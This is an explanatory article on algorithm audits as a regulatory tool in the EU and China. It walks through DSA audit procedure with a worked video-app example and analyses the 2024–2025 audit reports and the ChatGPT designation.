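# Algorithm audits as a regulatory tool in China and the European Union

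## What an algorithm audit is and who carries it out

An algorithm audit is a documented check of an algorithmic system, or of the controls around it, against stated criteria. The system may be the software that picks the next video in an app, a program that scores loan applicants, or a language model that answers questions. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the criteria and reports a conclusion that others can act on. The European Union and China both use such checks to enforce their laws, but in quite different ways. The EU requires the largest online platforms to hire private auditors every year, requires a conformity assessment for certain AI products before sale, and gives regulators powers to inspect. China requires companies to file their algorithms with the state and to review themselves. Chinese authorities also test generative models before launch and carry out inspections.

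People use "algorithm audit" to mean different things. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, applies "audit" to anything from a reading of policy documents to an inspection of code. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), a study of the first platform audits under EU law, limits "algorithmic auditing" to one method, in which researchers feed inputs to a system and study the outputs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* treats the term as another name for inspection against rules or norms, usually by regulators or professional auditors. Readers told that a system "passed an algorithm audit" therefore need to know which kind took place.

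The purpose of an algorithm audit is accountability, which a careless audit can undermine. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of forensic DNA software, warns of "audit washing", where a poor audit lends credibility to a system that does not work. It gives the example of New York City's law on hiring software, under which an audit can meet every legal requirement and still assess bias incompletely.

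Algorithm audits adapt a method that social scientists have long used to test for discrimination, in which they send out matched applicants, alike in all but race or sex, and compare the responses. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) similarly describes audits of automated decisions as experiments that control the factors behind an outcome. Christian Sandvig and colleagues applied the idea to online platforms. Jack Bandy later sorted the research into five methods, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) notes that the vast majority of studies use the four that examine outputs rather than code. In the best-known early case, the newsroom ProPublica compared predictions of reoffending from COMPAS, a tool used by American courts, with what defendants did over the following two years, and reported racial bias. By 2022, one review had counted 62 academic audits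 in English.

Risk assessments, benchmark tests and investigations are often mistaken for audits. In a risk assessment, the provider of a service identifies the harms it might cause and judges their likelihood and severity; an auditor may later check whether the provider did this carefully. A benchmark test produces a score, such as the share of a fixed set of questions that a language model answers correctly. The score becomes audit evidence only once somebody has decided what score the duty requires and shown that the test resembles real use. In an investigation, an authority uses its legal powers and can issue a binding decision. On 6 November 2026, for example, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* announced a provisional finding about a feed that recommends more of whatever a user dwells on, including videos about sadness or body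 image. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the Commission faulted both TikTok's assessment of the risk and its measures against it. An auditor's opinion is not binding, though a regulator may use it as evidence.

### From the claim to the follow-up

Suppose a video app has 60 million monthly users in the EU and its home feed learns from what each person watches. The app is subject to Article 38 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU regulation on online platforms. In the text the Council of the EU published, the provider must offer at least one option "which is not based on profiling" for each recommender system, meaning software that selects or ranks what a user sees. In EU data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, for instance to predict their interests. The company claims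 that it complies because users can switch to a feed called "Popular".

Nobody can test it as it stands. The auditor first needs audit criteria, the concrete standards that decide whether the company has met the duty. For this app they might be:

- Every recommender system in the app has the option, including the one that queues up the next video.
- The ranking of "Popular" uses no watch history, likes or inferred interests.
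- The switch sits where the videos appear. Article 27(3) of the DSA requires it to be "directly and easily accessible" there.
- The app presents both feeds equally and does not nudge users towards the profiled one, as the European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2025), advises in its guidelines.
- The app remembers the choice after the user closes it.

Much of the argument in a real audit is about this list. If "Popular" means popular in the user's country, the feed uses a location, and the criteria must specify beforehand whether that counts as profiling. The wording can also decide the result, as with YouTube, which EDRi, an association of digital rights groups, examined in February 2026. According to EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), users could reach the feed without profiling only by switching off their YouTube history, and the screens for setting up an account never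 mentioned that such a feed existed. YouTube passes if the criterion is "an option exists", but EDRi argues that it fails if the option must be "directly and easily accessible". EDRi is the complainant and no authority had ruled when it filed, but anyone with an account can repeat the steps.

To gather evidence, the auditor of the video app would next ask for the list of inputs to the "Popular" ranking, read the settings that control it, and interview the engineers. The auditor would then test the ranking with controlled accounts. One account would watch only football and another only cooking, and both would then switch to "Popular" at the same time and place. If the two feeds differ along those interests, and by more than the feeds of two accounts with the same history, watch history is probably affecting the ranking.

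Even the simplest of these checks can go wrong. The Dutch group Bits of Freedom won a court order requiring Meta to give Facebook and Instagram users an easy and lasting choice of timeline. An appeal court upheld the order and doubled the penalty for breaching it. The group then tested the apps repeatedly, as its *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes. Two months after many users had received the new design, at least four per cent still saw the old one. Meta also shows different groups different variants to find out which works best, so a tester who saw the wrong screen could not tell whether it was a bug, an experiment or a failure to comply. An auditor who tested only one phone could have concluded either that Meta complied or that it did not. Bits of Freedom, itself a party to the case, judged in August 2026 that Meta now seemed to comply. Meta has appealed to the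 highest court.

The auditor then gives an opinion. Under the DSA it is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires "reasonable" assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence. An auditor who cannot reach that level gives no conclusion, which is called a disclaimer of opinion, and must explain why. The follow-up is what the company must do next. In this example, the auditor might recommend moving the switch to the home screen within three months, and the company would have to report that it had done so or justify not doing so.

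### Documents, behaviour and internal workings

An auditor can look at three different things, which the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum calls governance, empirical and technical audit.

A governance audit covers documents and controls. For the video app, the auditor checks whether a written rule forbids using watch history in "Popular", who approves changes to the feed, and whether anyone monitors the result. Accountants work in the same way, and the first DSA audits followed ISAE 3000, a standard for assurance engagements, in which a professional firm gives an opinion on another party's claim. Its techniques include inspecting records, questioning staff, watching a procedure and repeating it. Solarova and colleagues object that these techniques suit ledgers and approval workflows, where a control that works today will work tomorrow unless someone changes it, but not a feed that keeps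 adapting to its users. The objection is reasonable, but records are also the main way to learn what the app did in the months before the auditor arrived, which a test run today cannot show.

An empirical audit tests how a system behaves. In 2021, for example, the Wall Street Journal used 100 automated accounts to see what TikTok would learn about them and recommend. Such tests seldom reveal why a system behaves as it does, but they can expose false documentation. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

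A technical audit examines the code, the training data and the model itself. It can show whether watch history is an input to the "Popular" ranking far more directly than any number of test accounts can. Australia's competition authority inspected the algorithms of the hotel site Trivago and found that they favoured hotels which paid Trivago higher commissions. Getting access to all of the components is difficult. *A Code-Level Audit of X* was conducted from outside the company with only some of the code, and it lists the points where the inquiry could not continue without access to staff or to settings that X had not disclosed.

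### Why these systems are opaque

A typical recommender system predicts, for each candidate video, the chance that this user will finish it, like it or share it. It multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × p(finish) + w₂ × p(like) + w₃ × p(share)

The app puts the videos with the highest scores at the top. Engineers choose the weights, and anyone with access can read them. The probabilities come from a model whose parameters, often many millions of numbers, were set by training on past user behaviour. If the app shows sad videos to sad people, that pattern is spread across the parameters rather than written in a line of code. A language model doesn't have even the short formula. Its parameters turn the text so far into probabilities for the next fragment of a word, and the software usually draws a fragment at random according to those probabilities, so the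 same question can get different answers.

Algorithms can be opaque in two ways. The first is secrecy. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising to minors on TikTok, describes recommender systems as largely closed to outside inspection, which is why outsiders study the systems' behaviour instead. The second is that even the company's own engineers, who can read every parameter, may be unable to say what the system will do in a new case, so disclosure would solve only the first problem. The British regulators point out that knowing every output would require trying every input, which is impossible. Models also change, in some cases daily, so audit findings become outdated.

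How much this matters depends on the duty. A screenshot can show whether the app has a switch. An engineer can demonstrate from the data flows whether "Popular" receives watch history as an input. Whether the profiled feed worsens the health of vulnerable teenagers is opaque in both senses, and depends on the teenagers as well as the software.

### Who audits, who pays and who reads the result

| Auditor | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the result |
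|---|---|---|---|
| The provider itself | The provider | The provider | Management, and a regulator where the law requires it |
| A firm the provider hires | The provider | The provider | The provider; under the DSA also the regulators, and the public in an edited version |
| A body approved by the state | Usually the provider, from the approved bodies | The provider | The provider and the authorities; the public mostly sees a certificate or mark |
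| A regulator | The regulator | The public purse or a levy on the industry | The regulator and the provider; the public if the regulator publishes a decision |
| Outside researchers | The researchers themselves | Grants, employers or donors | Everyone, once they publish |

Providers that audit their own systems have better access than any other auditor, but they are also the least credible. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues designed a five-stage procedure for such audits (scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection), which relies on engineers to cooperate and hand over design files. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) observe in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders seldom learn the results of these audits.

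A hired firm brings an outside view, but it depends on the company it audits for its fee. The DSA bans fees that vary with the result and requires the audit report to include a declaration of interests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of leading AI developers, would add standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from seeking out a lenient auditor.

The state-approved bodies in EU law are notified bodies, which member states designate to carry out conformity assessments under the AI Act. The Act lets the makers of most AI systems in fields such as hiring and education assess their own systems, so Verma and colleagues overstate the role of notified bodies by extending it across those whole fields.

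Regulators choose what to examine and can compel companies to answer. Under the DSA, they can demand data and an explanation of how a recommender system works and how the company tests it. Platforms also pay for this oversight, through a yearly fee of at most 0.05 per cent of worldwide net income, but they have no say in who examines them.

Outside researchers can study questions that no client would pay to have answered. They usually have the weakest access and sometimes face legal threats, as researchers at New York University did when they studied political disinformation on Facebook. Under the DSA, "vetted" researchers can obtain internal data to study systemic risks, meaning society-wide harms that stem from a service. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge.

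### The authorities in the EU and China

In the EU, the responsible body depends on the law. The European Commission alone enforces the DSA duties that apply only to very large services, including Article 38. It shares enforcement of those services' other DSA duties with the national regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator, in the country where the company has its EU base. For YouTube, that country is Ireland. EDRi filed its complaint with the Belgian regulator, which can pass it on. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots and many other products. National market surveillance authorities check most other AI systems on sale. Data protection authorities oversee the use of personal data, so one of them and the Commission could investigate the video app's profiled feed at the same time.

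China's lead agency is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has provincial offices and keeps the register of filed algorithms. It works alongside the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police and handles network security and crime; the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which licenses internet services and polices apps; and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which deals with competition, pricing and consumer protection. The four jointly issued the rules on recommendation algorithms that have applied since March 2022. Article 17 of those rules contains nearly the same duty as the one in the running example. A provider must offer either an option that does not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn algorithmic recommendation off. The CAC also coordinates data protection, for which China has no separate authority.

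## Carrying out the yearly audit under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the DSA requires the provider of every very large service to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. A very large service is a platform or search engine that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audit covers the duties in Chapter III of the DSA, from handling complaints to assessing systemic risks, and any commitments the provider has made under codes of conduct or crisis protocols. The DSA contains little on method, so the Commission set out the audit steps, the standard of evidence and a report template in Delegated Regulation 2024/436.

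### From designation to a signed contract

The process begins when the Commission designates a service and notifies its provider. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, the extra duties apply four months after the notification, and the provider must complete its first risk assessment by then. The first audit period starts on that same date, and the auditor must complete the report within a year. Each later audit covers the time from the end of the previous audit period, so that there are no gaps.

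The provider chooses the auditor but must first check its independence. The auditor may not have sold the provider other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it. Advice on internal controls, staff training, software development and a one-off test of a moderation system count as other services. An ordinary audit of the company's accounts does not, so the firm that audits a platform's accounts can also audit its compliance with the DSA. Nobody may audit the same provider for more than ten consecutive years.

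Few firms know auditing, machine learning and fundamental rights equally well. The provider may therefore hire several, or one that subcontracts. Each firm must be independent, but they may pool their expertise.

The audit also covers the provider's compliance with Article 37, so the auditor examines how the provider handled the previous year's audit. If the same firm carried out that audit, it must explain in its report how it remained objective.

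The provider and the auditor then sign an agreement that lists every duty to be audited, the dates, the contact points for data requests and a procedure for disputes. The auditor must attach this agreement to the report. It is worth reading early when judging an audit, because it can show what the auditor agreed not to do.

### What the provider hands over

Before the audit begins, the provider must send the auditor a description of its internal controls for each duty, with the measurements and benchmarks it uses to monitor compliance. An internal control is any process or test the company uses to comply with the law. For the video app from the previous section, one control might be an automatic check that blocks any new version of the "Popular" feed if it reads watch history. A benchmark might be that the app remembers a user's choice of feed for at least 30 days.

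The provider must also explain who makes decisions, how its IT systems store and process data, and how its algorithms interact. If it has analysed its own risk of non-compliance, it must send that analysis too. The auditor can ask for more at any time, including personal data, interviews with engineers and access to test environments. The provider may not influence the auditor's choice of methods.

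### Who decides what a vague duty means

Many duties in the DSA contain imprecise terms that somebody has to define before an audit can start. Article 23, for instance, requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" provide manifestly illegal content. Facebook's definition starts at seven infringements in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. An auditor can easily check whether Facebook applies this block, but auditors and their critics disagree about who should answer the legal question of whether seven is too many.

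Under the Delegated Regulation, the auditor defines the audit criteria "on the basis of" the information the provider supplies, including its benchmarks. Deloitte, which audits LinkedIn under the DSA, interprets this in its *Internet Regulation Updater* as leaving the choice of criteria to the company. It notes that the final text dropped any suggestion that auditors should substitute their own criteria for management's, a change many audit firms and platforms had requested. One of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, supports that reading. Under it, the conclusion should be "positive with comments" if a provider complies according to its own benchmarks but the auditor has remarks on them.

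In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel objects that an audit against the provider's own benchmarks tests compliance with the provider's reading of the law. Article 37 requires the auditor to assess compliance with the DSA itself, and he argues that the benchmarks can supply only the metrics. He cites the accounting firm EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, which says that EY will give no "opinions of legal interpretation". He responds to the worry that auditors would interpret the law differently by arguing that the DSA is meant to gather views from many parties on what diligence requires, much as lower courts differ before a consensus forms.

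Whether the auditor follows the recital or Holznagel's argument can change the result. Suppose the video app discards a user's choice of feed after 30 days, as its benchmark allows, but the auditor believes that Article 38 requires a lasting choice. The auditor would write "positive with comments" under the recital, but the conclusion should be "negative" under Holznagel's argument.

Holznagel's argument is stronger where a benchmark allows something that the DSA forbids, since a regulation that supplements the DSA cannot relax it. Accountants cannot use their own standard as an excuse either, because the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) requires the practitioner to determine whether the criteria are suitable, including whether they are complete and neutral. But where a benchmark reflects one of several defensible readings of the DSA, an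 auditor has less reason to overrule it. The safest course is to print the provider's benchmark beside the auditor's own reading, cite the guidance or case law that supports the auditor's reading, and report the result under both.

In its response to the consultation on the draft regulation, the audit firm Forvis Mazars expected the problem to ease in the second round of audits, in 2025, as a common understanding of the criteria developed.

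### Risk analysis and the threshold for failure

Next the auditor estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, separately for each duty. The Delegated Regulation divides this audit risk into inherent risk, which comes from the nature of the service and the duty; control risk, the chance that the provider's controls miss an error; and detection risk, the chance that the auditor misses it too. Financial auditors often combine them in a formula:

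audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the auditor of the video app puts the chance that such a feed breaches Article 38 at 40 per cent, and the chance that the company's controls would miss the breach at 50 per cent. To keep the overall risk at 5 per cent, the auditor can accept a detection risk of 25 per cent, because 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the controls prove worthless, control risk rises to 100 per cent and the acceptable detection risk halves to 12.5 per cent, so the auditor needs more or better tests. These inputs are judgements. The regulation requires the auditor to write a risk analysis before the work starts and update it when new evidence changes the assessment, but it doesn't require this calculation.

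The auditor must also set a materiality threshold in advance, the point beyond which errors would affect the conclusion. If 4 per cent of the app's 60 million users, or 2.4 million people, cannot find the switch to "Popular", the app passes under a threshold of 5 per cent and fails under one of 1 per cent. The regulation sets no figure and lets the auditor express the threshold in words, so a reader has to look up what the auditor chose.

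All this is meant to provide the "reasonable" assurance that the regulation requires, in which the auditor must state whether the provider complied. Accountants also offer a weaker kind, limited assurance, in which they report only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a breach.

### Evidence, and when the auditor must test

The Delegated Regulation distinguishes substantive analytical procedures from tests. In a substantive analytical procedure, the auditor studies information to infer whether the provider complies, for example by comparing the app's documentation with its logs. A test is a measurement, experiment or other check, such as running controlled accounts through the feed.

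For every duty, the auditor must test the provider's internal controls and apply analytical procedures to both those controls and the provider's compliance. The auditor has to test compliance directly, including how an algorithm behaves, only if it has "reasonable doubts" or considers a test necessary. An auditor of the video app must therefore always test the check that keeps watch history out of the "Popular" feed, but might never test the feed itself.

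Doubts can arise from the auditor's own scepticism, from outside indications or from events during the audit, such as a crisis. The regulation's examples of outside indications are guidance from the Commission and reports by the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. The list is open, and Holznagel argues that a formal investigation or well-founded criticism should also count. He adds that journalists, researchers and whistleblowers have raised so many concerns about recommender systems that an auditor could hardly have no doubts about them. The recitals go further than the articles, since they recommend tests for algorithmic systems without mentioning doubts. They suggest reproducing the provider's accuracy figures independently, running the system in a simulated environment and collecting data from the live service. Recitals guide interpretation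 but create no duties, so an auditor who skips such tests has to justify having no doubts.

Evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, whoever supplied it. The regulation's definition of a misstatement covers errors in the test environment as well as in documents. If the provider offers a copy of the app whose feed behaves differently from the live app's, the copy is a misstatement, and the auditor should compare the two feeds before relying on the copy.

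The provider may not interfere with the choice of sample. The sample must represent the whole audited period, including important changes to the service, and account for personalisation and groups such as minors. For a video app, a sample of a thousand adult accounts from one week in June would not be enough if the company replaced its ranking model in September or if teenagers get a different feed. The auditor must justify the sample's size and method in the report.

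### Techniques from financial auditing

The DSA requires auditors to follow codes of practice or appropriate standards, but it doesn't prescribe ISAE 3000. That standard's techniques were developed for auditing accounts and inventory, and some work better than others on a recommender system.

| Technique | In a financial audit | For the video app | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Reading invoices and contracts | Reading the ranking code, its settings and the record of changes | Whether the live app runs that code |
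| Observation | Watching staff count stock | Watching engineers approve and release a change to the feed | Whether they work the same way when nobody is watching |
| Inquiry | Asking managers about an unpaid debt | Asking engineers which inputs the ranking receives and why a weight changed | Whether the answers are right |
| Confirmation | Asking a bank to state a balance in writing | Asking a moderation contractor or software supplier what data it receives and delivers | How the feed ranks videos, which few outsiders know |
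| Re-performance | Repeating a reconciliation of accounts | Running the ranking again on recorded inputs and comparing the order | Whether that order harms anyone |

Re-performance can reveal the most about a recommender, but it can be shallow. Suppose the log for one video contains a 0.6 chance that the user finishes it, a 0.1 chance that they like it and a 0.02 chance that they share it, with weights of 1, 2 and 5. The auditor can multiply each chance by its weight, add the results to get 0.9 and find the same score in the log. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test how the model produced the 0.6. To check that, the auditor needs the version of the model that ran that day and all the inputs it received. A company that updates its model daily and keeps no old versions cannot provide these, so the auditor should ask the company to keep each version and its inputs from the start of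 the audited period.

Confirmation from third parties loses more of its value than other audit methods when auditors examine algorithms instead of financial accounts. A bank's letter confirming a company's balance is strong evidence because the bank keeps its own records and has no reason to misstate them in its customer's favour. Usually no independent party holds a comparable record of a platform's rankings. The closest substitute is data that users or researchers have collected themselves.

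### Auditing a risk assessment and the measures against the risks

Articles 34 and 35 are the hardest duties to audit, because the provider itself decides which risks matter and what to do about them. Article 34 requires it to assess four groups of systemic risk:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security;
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being.

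The provider has to consider how its recommender systems, moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and use of data affect each one.

Under the Delegated Regulation, the auditor examines how the provider identified the risks, including differences between countries and languages, and how it judged their probability and severity. The auditor also examines which sources the provider used and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. A provider must assess any new feature that is likely to have a critical impact on the risks before launching it, so the auditor checks whether the provider identified those features correctly. The provider must keep the supporting documents for at least three years. The auditor also reviews the work of the compliance officers and the role of senior management.

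If the company behind the video app planned to start playing the next video automatically, the auditor would look for an assessment dated before the launch. The auditor would then ask what evidence supported it, whether anyone had consulted teenagers or their parents, and whether that evidence justified a "low" rating for lost sleep.

Much of this concerns procedure, and Holznagel fears that the long list of "how" questions encourages auditors to consider only procedure. But auditors must also judge whether the risks "are appropriately identified" and whether the assessment "was appropriate", which they cannot do without a view of the risks themselves. In its consultation response, *Auditing platforms under the DSA*, the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) was sceptical of numerical scores for probability and severity. It proposed standardised risk scenarios, which would make audits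 easier to compare, and wanted auditors to be encouraged or even required to consult civil society. Under the final rules, the auditor lists any third parties consulted and what they contributed, but need not consult any.

For Article 35, the auditor assesses whether the provider's measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", whether together they respond to all the risks, and whether the provider had good grounds for rejecting measures that the DSA suggests. The auditor must also compare how the provider addressed the risks before and after it introduced each measure.

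A before-and-after comparison can be misleading. Suppose the video app limits runs of sad videos for minors in June, and the share of sad videos in teenagers' feeds falls from 8 per cent in May to 5 per cent in July. The limit may have worked, or teenagers may watch different things in the summer holidays. If the company introduced the limit for a random half of teenage accounts first, the auditor can compare the two halves over the same weeks to see whether the limit made a difference. The regulation doesn't require such an experiment, but platforms run them routinely, and an auditor can ask for the results. Even a clear effect on the feed wouldn't show whether the teenagers felt better.

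### Opinion, recommendations and publication

The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and then combines these conclusions into one opinion on Chapter III, with separate opinions for codes of conduct and crisis protocols. A single "negative" conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. The conclusions on individual duties are therefore far more informative than an overall "negative", which doesn't show how many duties the provider breached. "Positive with comments" means that the provider complied, and the comments may concern only the benchmarks or improvements that would not alter the conclusion. If the provider broke a rule for only part of the year, the report must record that.

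The rules are less clear about duties on which the auditor reaches no conclusion. The auditor cannot then give an overall "positive", which requires a positive conclusion on every duty. Read literally, however, the rules allow an overall "positive with comments" if at least one duty receives that conclusion and none receives a negative one. A provider could therefore get this overall opinion even if the auditor reached no conclusion on the most important duties.

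Unless the overall opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe. Each recommendation must relate to a particular duty on which the conclusion is "positive with comments" or "negative". Within one month of receiving the recommendations, the provider must adopt an audit implementation report that sets out what it will do. It may decline a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures it has taken. Forvis Mazars pointed out that the draft regulation did not say whether anyone would audit this implementation report. The final text addresses this indirectly by requiring the next year's auditor to check compliance with Article 37, which includes the duty to produce the report.

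The provider sends the audit report to the Commission and its national regulator without undue delay. Within three months of receiving it, the provider must publish it together with the implementation report, the results of the risk assessment and the measures taken against the risks. It may remove confidential information and anything that could expose security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. The regulators still receive the full version, with the reasons for each removal.

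### When ChatGPT's first audit falls due

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, as a very large search engine. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web to answer questions. The dates below assume that the Commission notified OpenAI on the day of the announcement.

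| Step | Deadline in the legal text | Latest date for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Extra duties begin; first risk assessment due | Four months after notification | 31 December 2026 |
| Audited period begins | Four months after notification | 31 December 2026 |
| Audit report complete | Within a year of the start of the audited period | End of December 2027 |
| Implementation report, if the opinion is not "positive" | One month after receiving the recommendations | End of January 2028 |
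| Publication | Three months after receiving the audit report | End of March 2028 |

The audited period itself must end some time before December 2027, to leave the auditor time to finish the work.

The scope of the ChatGPT audit is less certain. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the search function is now subject to risk assessment and independent audit. The European Commission says it can also examine "any related system" where applicable. The Commission had not yet published the designation decision when it updated its list of designated services on 6 November 2026. OpenAI and its auditor will need to settle whether answers that ChatGPT writes without searching the web are in scope, and the auditor should state this in the audit criteria.

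Article 38, the duty in the video app example, applies only to platforms, so ChatGPT's auditor will not have to look for a feed without profiling. Articles 34 and 35 will matter much more. For chat functions built on large language models, the Delegated Regulation's recitals advise the auditor to assess the provider's controls first, then choose tests based on how robust they are. If the controls are weak or inconclusive, the auditor should combine several methods, including tests in a simulated environment.

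## Judging the audit reports published since 2024

The first audit reports under the DSA came out at the end of 2024 and the second round a year later. A third round began to appear in late 2026. Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, do most of the audits. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* attributes 17 of the first 19 to them. Of the 19 services that have published two rounds of reports, only AliExpress and X changed auditors between rounds.

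### Three rounds of opinions

The figures for the first two rounds come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG audits companies under the DSA, including TikTok, so it is partly assessing its own work. But the audit reports are public, and anyone can repeat the count.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Reports counted | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 16 (84%) | 19 (83%) |
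| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The share of negative conclusions on individual duties almost halved, but most services still received a negative overall opinion, because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, Wikipedia's was the only report in 2024 without a negative conclusion. In 2025 the adult site Stripchat received the only positive overall opinion, and Snapchat received the only one that was positive with comments. KPMG inferred both opinions from the conclusions on individual duties, since neither report stated an overall opinion.

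The improvement may be smaller than it looks. In each year the three shares for individual obligations add up to 100 per cent, so KPMG must have left out the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. If an auditor gives no conclusion where last year's auditor gave a negative one, the negative share falls even though the platform has changed nothing. This happened at X. The figures for individual services also need careful reading. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions in 2024 to the highest negative share of any service in 2025. But its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the DSA, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every obligation in the article, so one failure could count several times.

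No comparable count exists yet for the third round. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the round's main themes but does not tally the opinions, and companies had not published all of their documents when the article appeared on 1 December 2026. Later rounds will cover more services, because the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to its list in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

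The results for individual duties are more informative than the totals. These are KPMG's figures for a few of them in the 2025 round:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to contest it (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Protect minors (Article 28(1)) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
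| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Take measures against those risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Offer a recommender option without profiling (Article 38) | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Give researchers access to public data (Article 40(12)) | 67% | 10% | 0% | 24% |

Auditors failed 43 per cent of services on Article 16(5), which covers notifications of decisions, but only 5 per cent on Article 34(1), which covers assessments of society-wide risks. Part of the gap probably exists because notifications are easier to audit. An auditor can sample decisions and check whether each message went out on time and mentioned the ways to appeal. To fail a risk assessment, an auditor has to argue that the provider misjudged a risk, and few have done so. Auditors have sometimes failed services on other questions of judgement, as when one service received a negative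 conclusion on Article 25, which bans manipulative design, because of its endless scrolling and time-limited offers.

Negative conclusions on recommender systems fell from between 13 and 25 per cent in 2024, depending on the provision, to zero in 2025. The remaining comments mostly concern how platforms explain the weight of each factor in the ranking. How reassuring these results are depends on how the auditors tested.

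### How auditors tested the same duties

Solarova and colleagues compared four first-round audit reports, totalling about 180 pages, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. EY audited the first three services and KPMG audited TikTok. The researchers chose three sets of rules that an auditor can hardly check from documents alone: users' control over recommender systems, the ban on showing minors adverts based on profiling, and the ban on targeting adverts with sensitive data such as health or political opinions. For each platform and set of rules, they recorded how the auditor claimed to have checked compliance, what evidence it cited, how it interpreted vague terms and what it concluded.

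| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users choose how the service recommends content (Article 27(3)) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the setting | Checked that the setting was there and easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the setting had worked all year |
| Show minors no adverts based on profiling (Article 28(2)) | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, with no method or error rate | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows no adverts to users it identifies as minors | Gave no conclusion on the neighbouring duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation |
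| Do not target adverts with sensitive data (Article 26(3)) | Checked that advertisers can choose only from permitted categories | Relied on a contract that makes others responsible for the data in a campaign | Tested that the system blocks adverts containing forbidden keywords |

On Article 27(3), EY's test of YouTube was the most useful because it looked at what the service recommends, but it shows only that the setting changes the recommendations. In the video app from the earlier sections, the "Popular" feed could pass the same test by looking quite different from the profiled one and still use watch history. The checks on sensitive data have a similar gap. A list of permitted categories prevents an advertiser from choosing "people with diabetes", but the advertiser may reach much the same people by targeting an interest in sugar-free recipes.

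Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok received worse results when KPMG admitted what it could not establish, while EY's unsupported claims about YouTube led to positive conclusions. If that pattern is general, auditors have an incentive not to disclose weak evidence. But the study gives it limited support, because in the case of minors, KPMG withheld its conclusion due to the Commission's investigation, and that conclusion concerned Article 28(1), not Article 28(2), which the study set out to compare.

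The study is also limited because the researchers had only the public versions of the reports, and the missing error rates may exist in confidential annexes. They could not verify that the auditors did what they reported, or learn how they reasoned. KPMG produced only one of the four reports, so the comparison cannot separate the habits of the two firms from differences between the platforms. But EY audited both YouTube and Facebook on the same duty in the same year, so a difference between firms does not explain the contrast between those two audits.

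EY's other audits vary too. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) describes how EY examined recommender systems at Pinterest and Snapchat. At Pinterest, EY tested compliance with the duty itself by reading documentation and code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters. At Snapchat, it took a sample of systems from an inventory and checked that the company had tested and approved them under its own policies, which mainly shows that the company follows its own procedures.

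The platforms' definitions differed as well. Pinterest defined users' controls as "directly and easily accessible" if there was a pop-up where the recommendations appear and users could reach the controls in one click. Snap, which owns Snapchat, required only that the tools be available to all users. A positive audit conclusion for Snapchat therefore establishes less than one for Pinterest.

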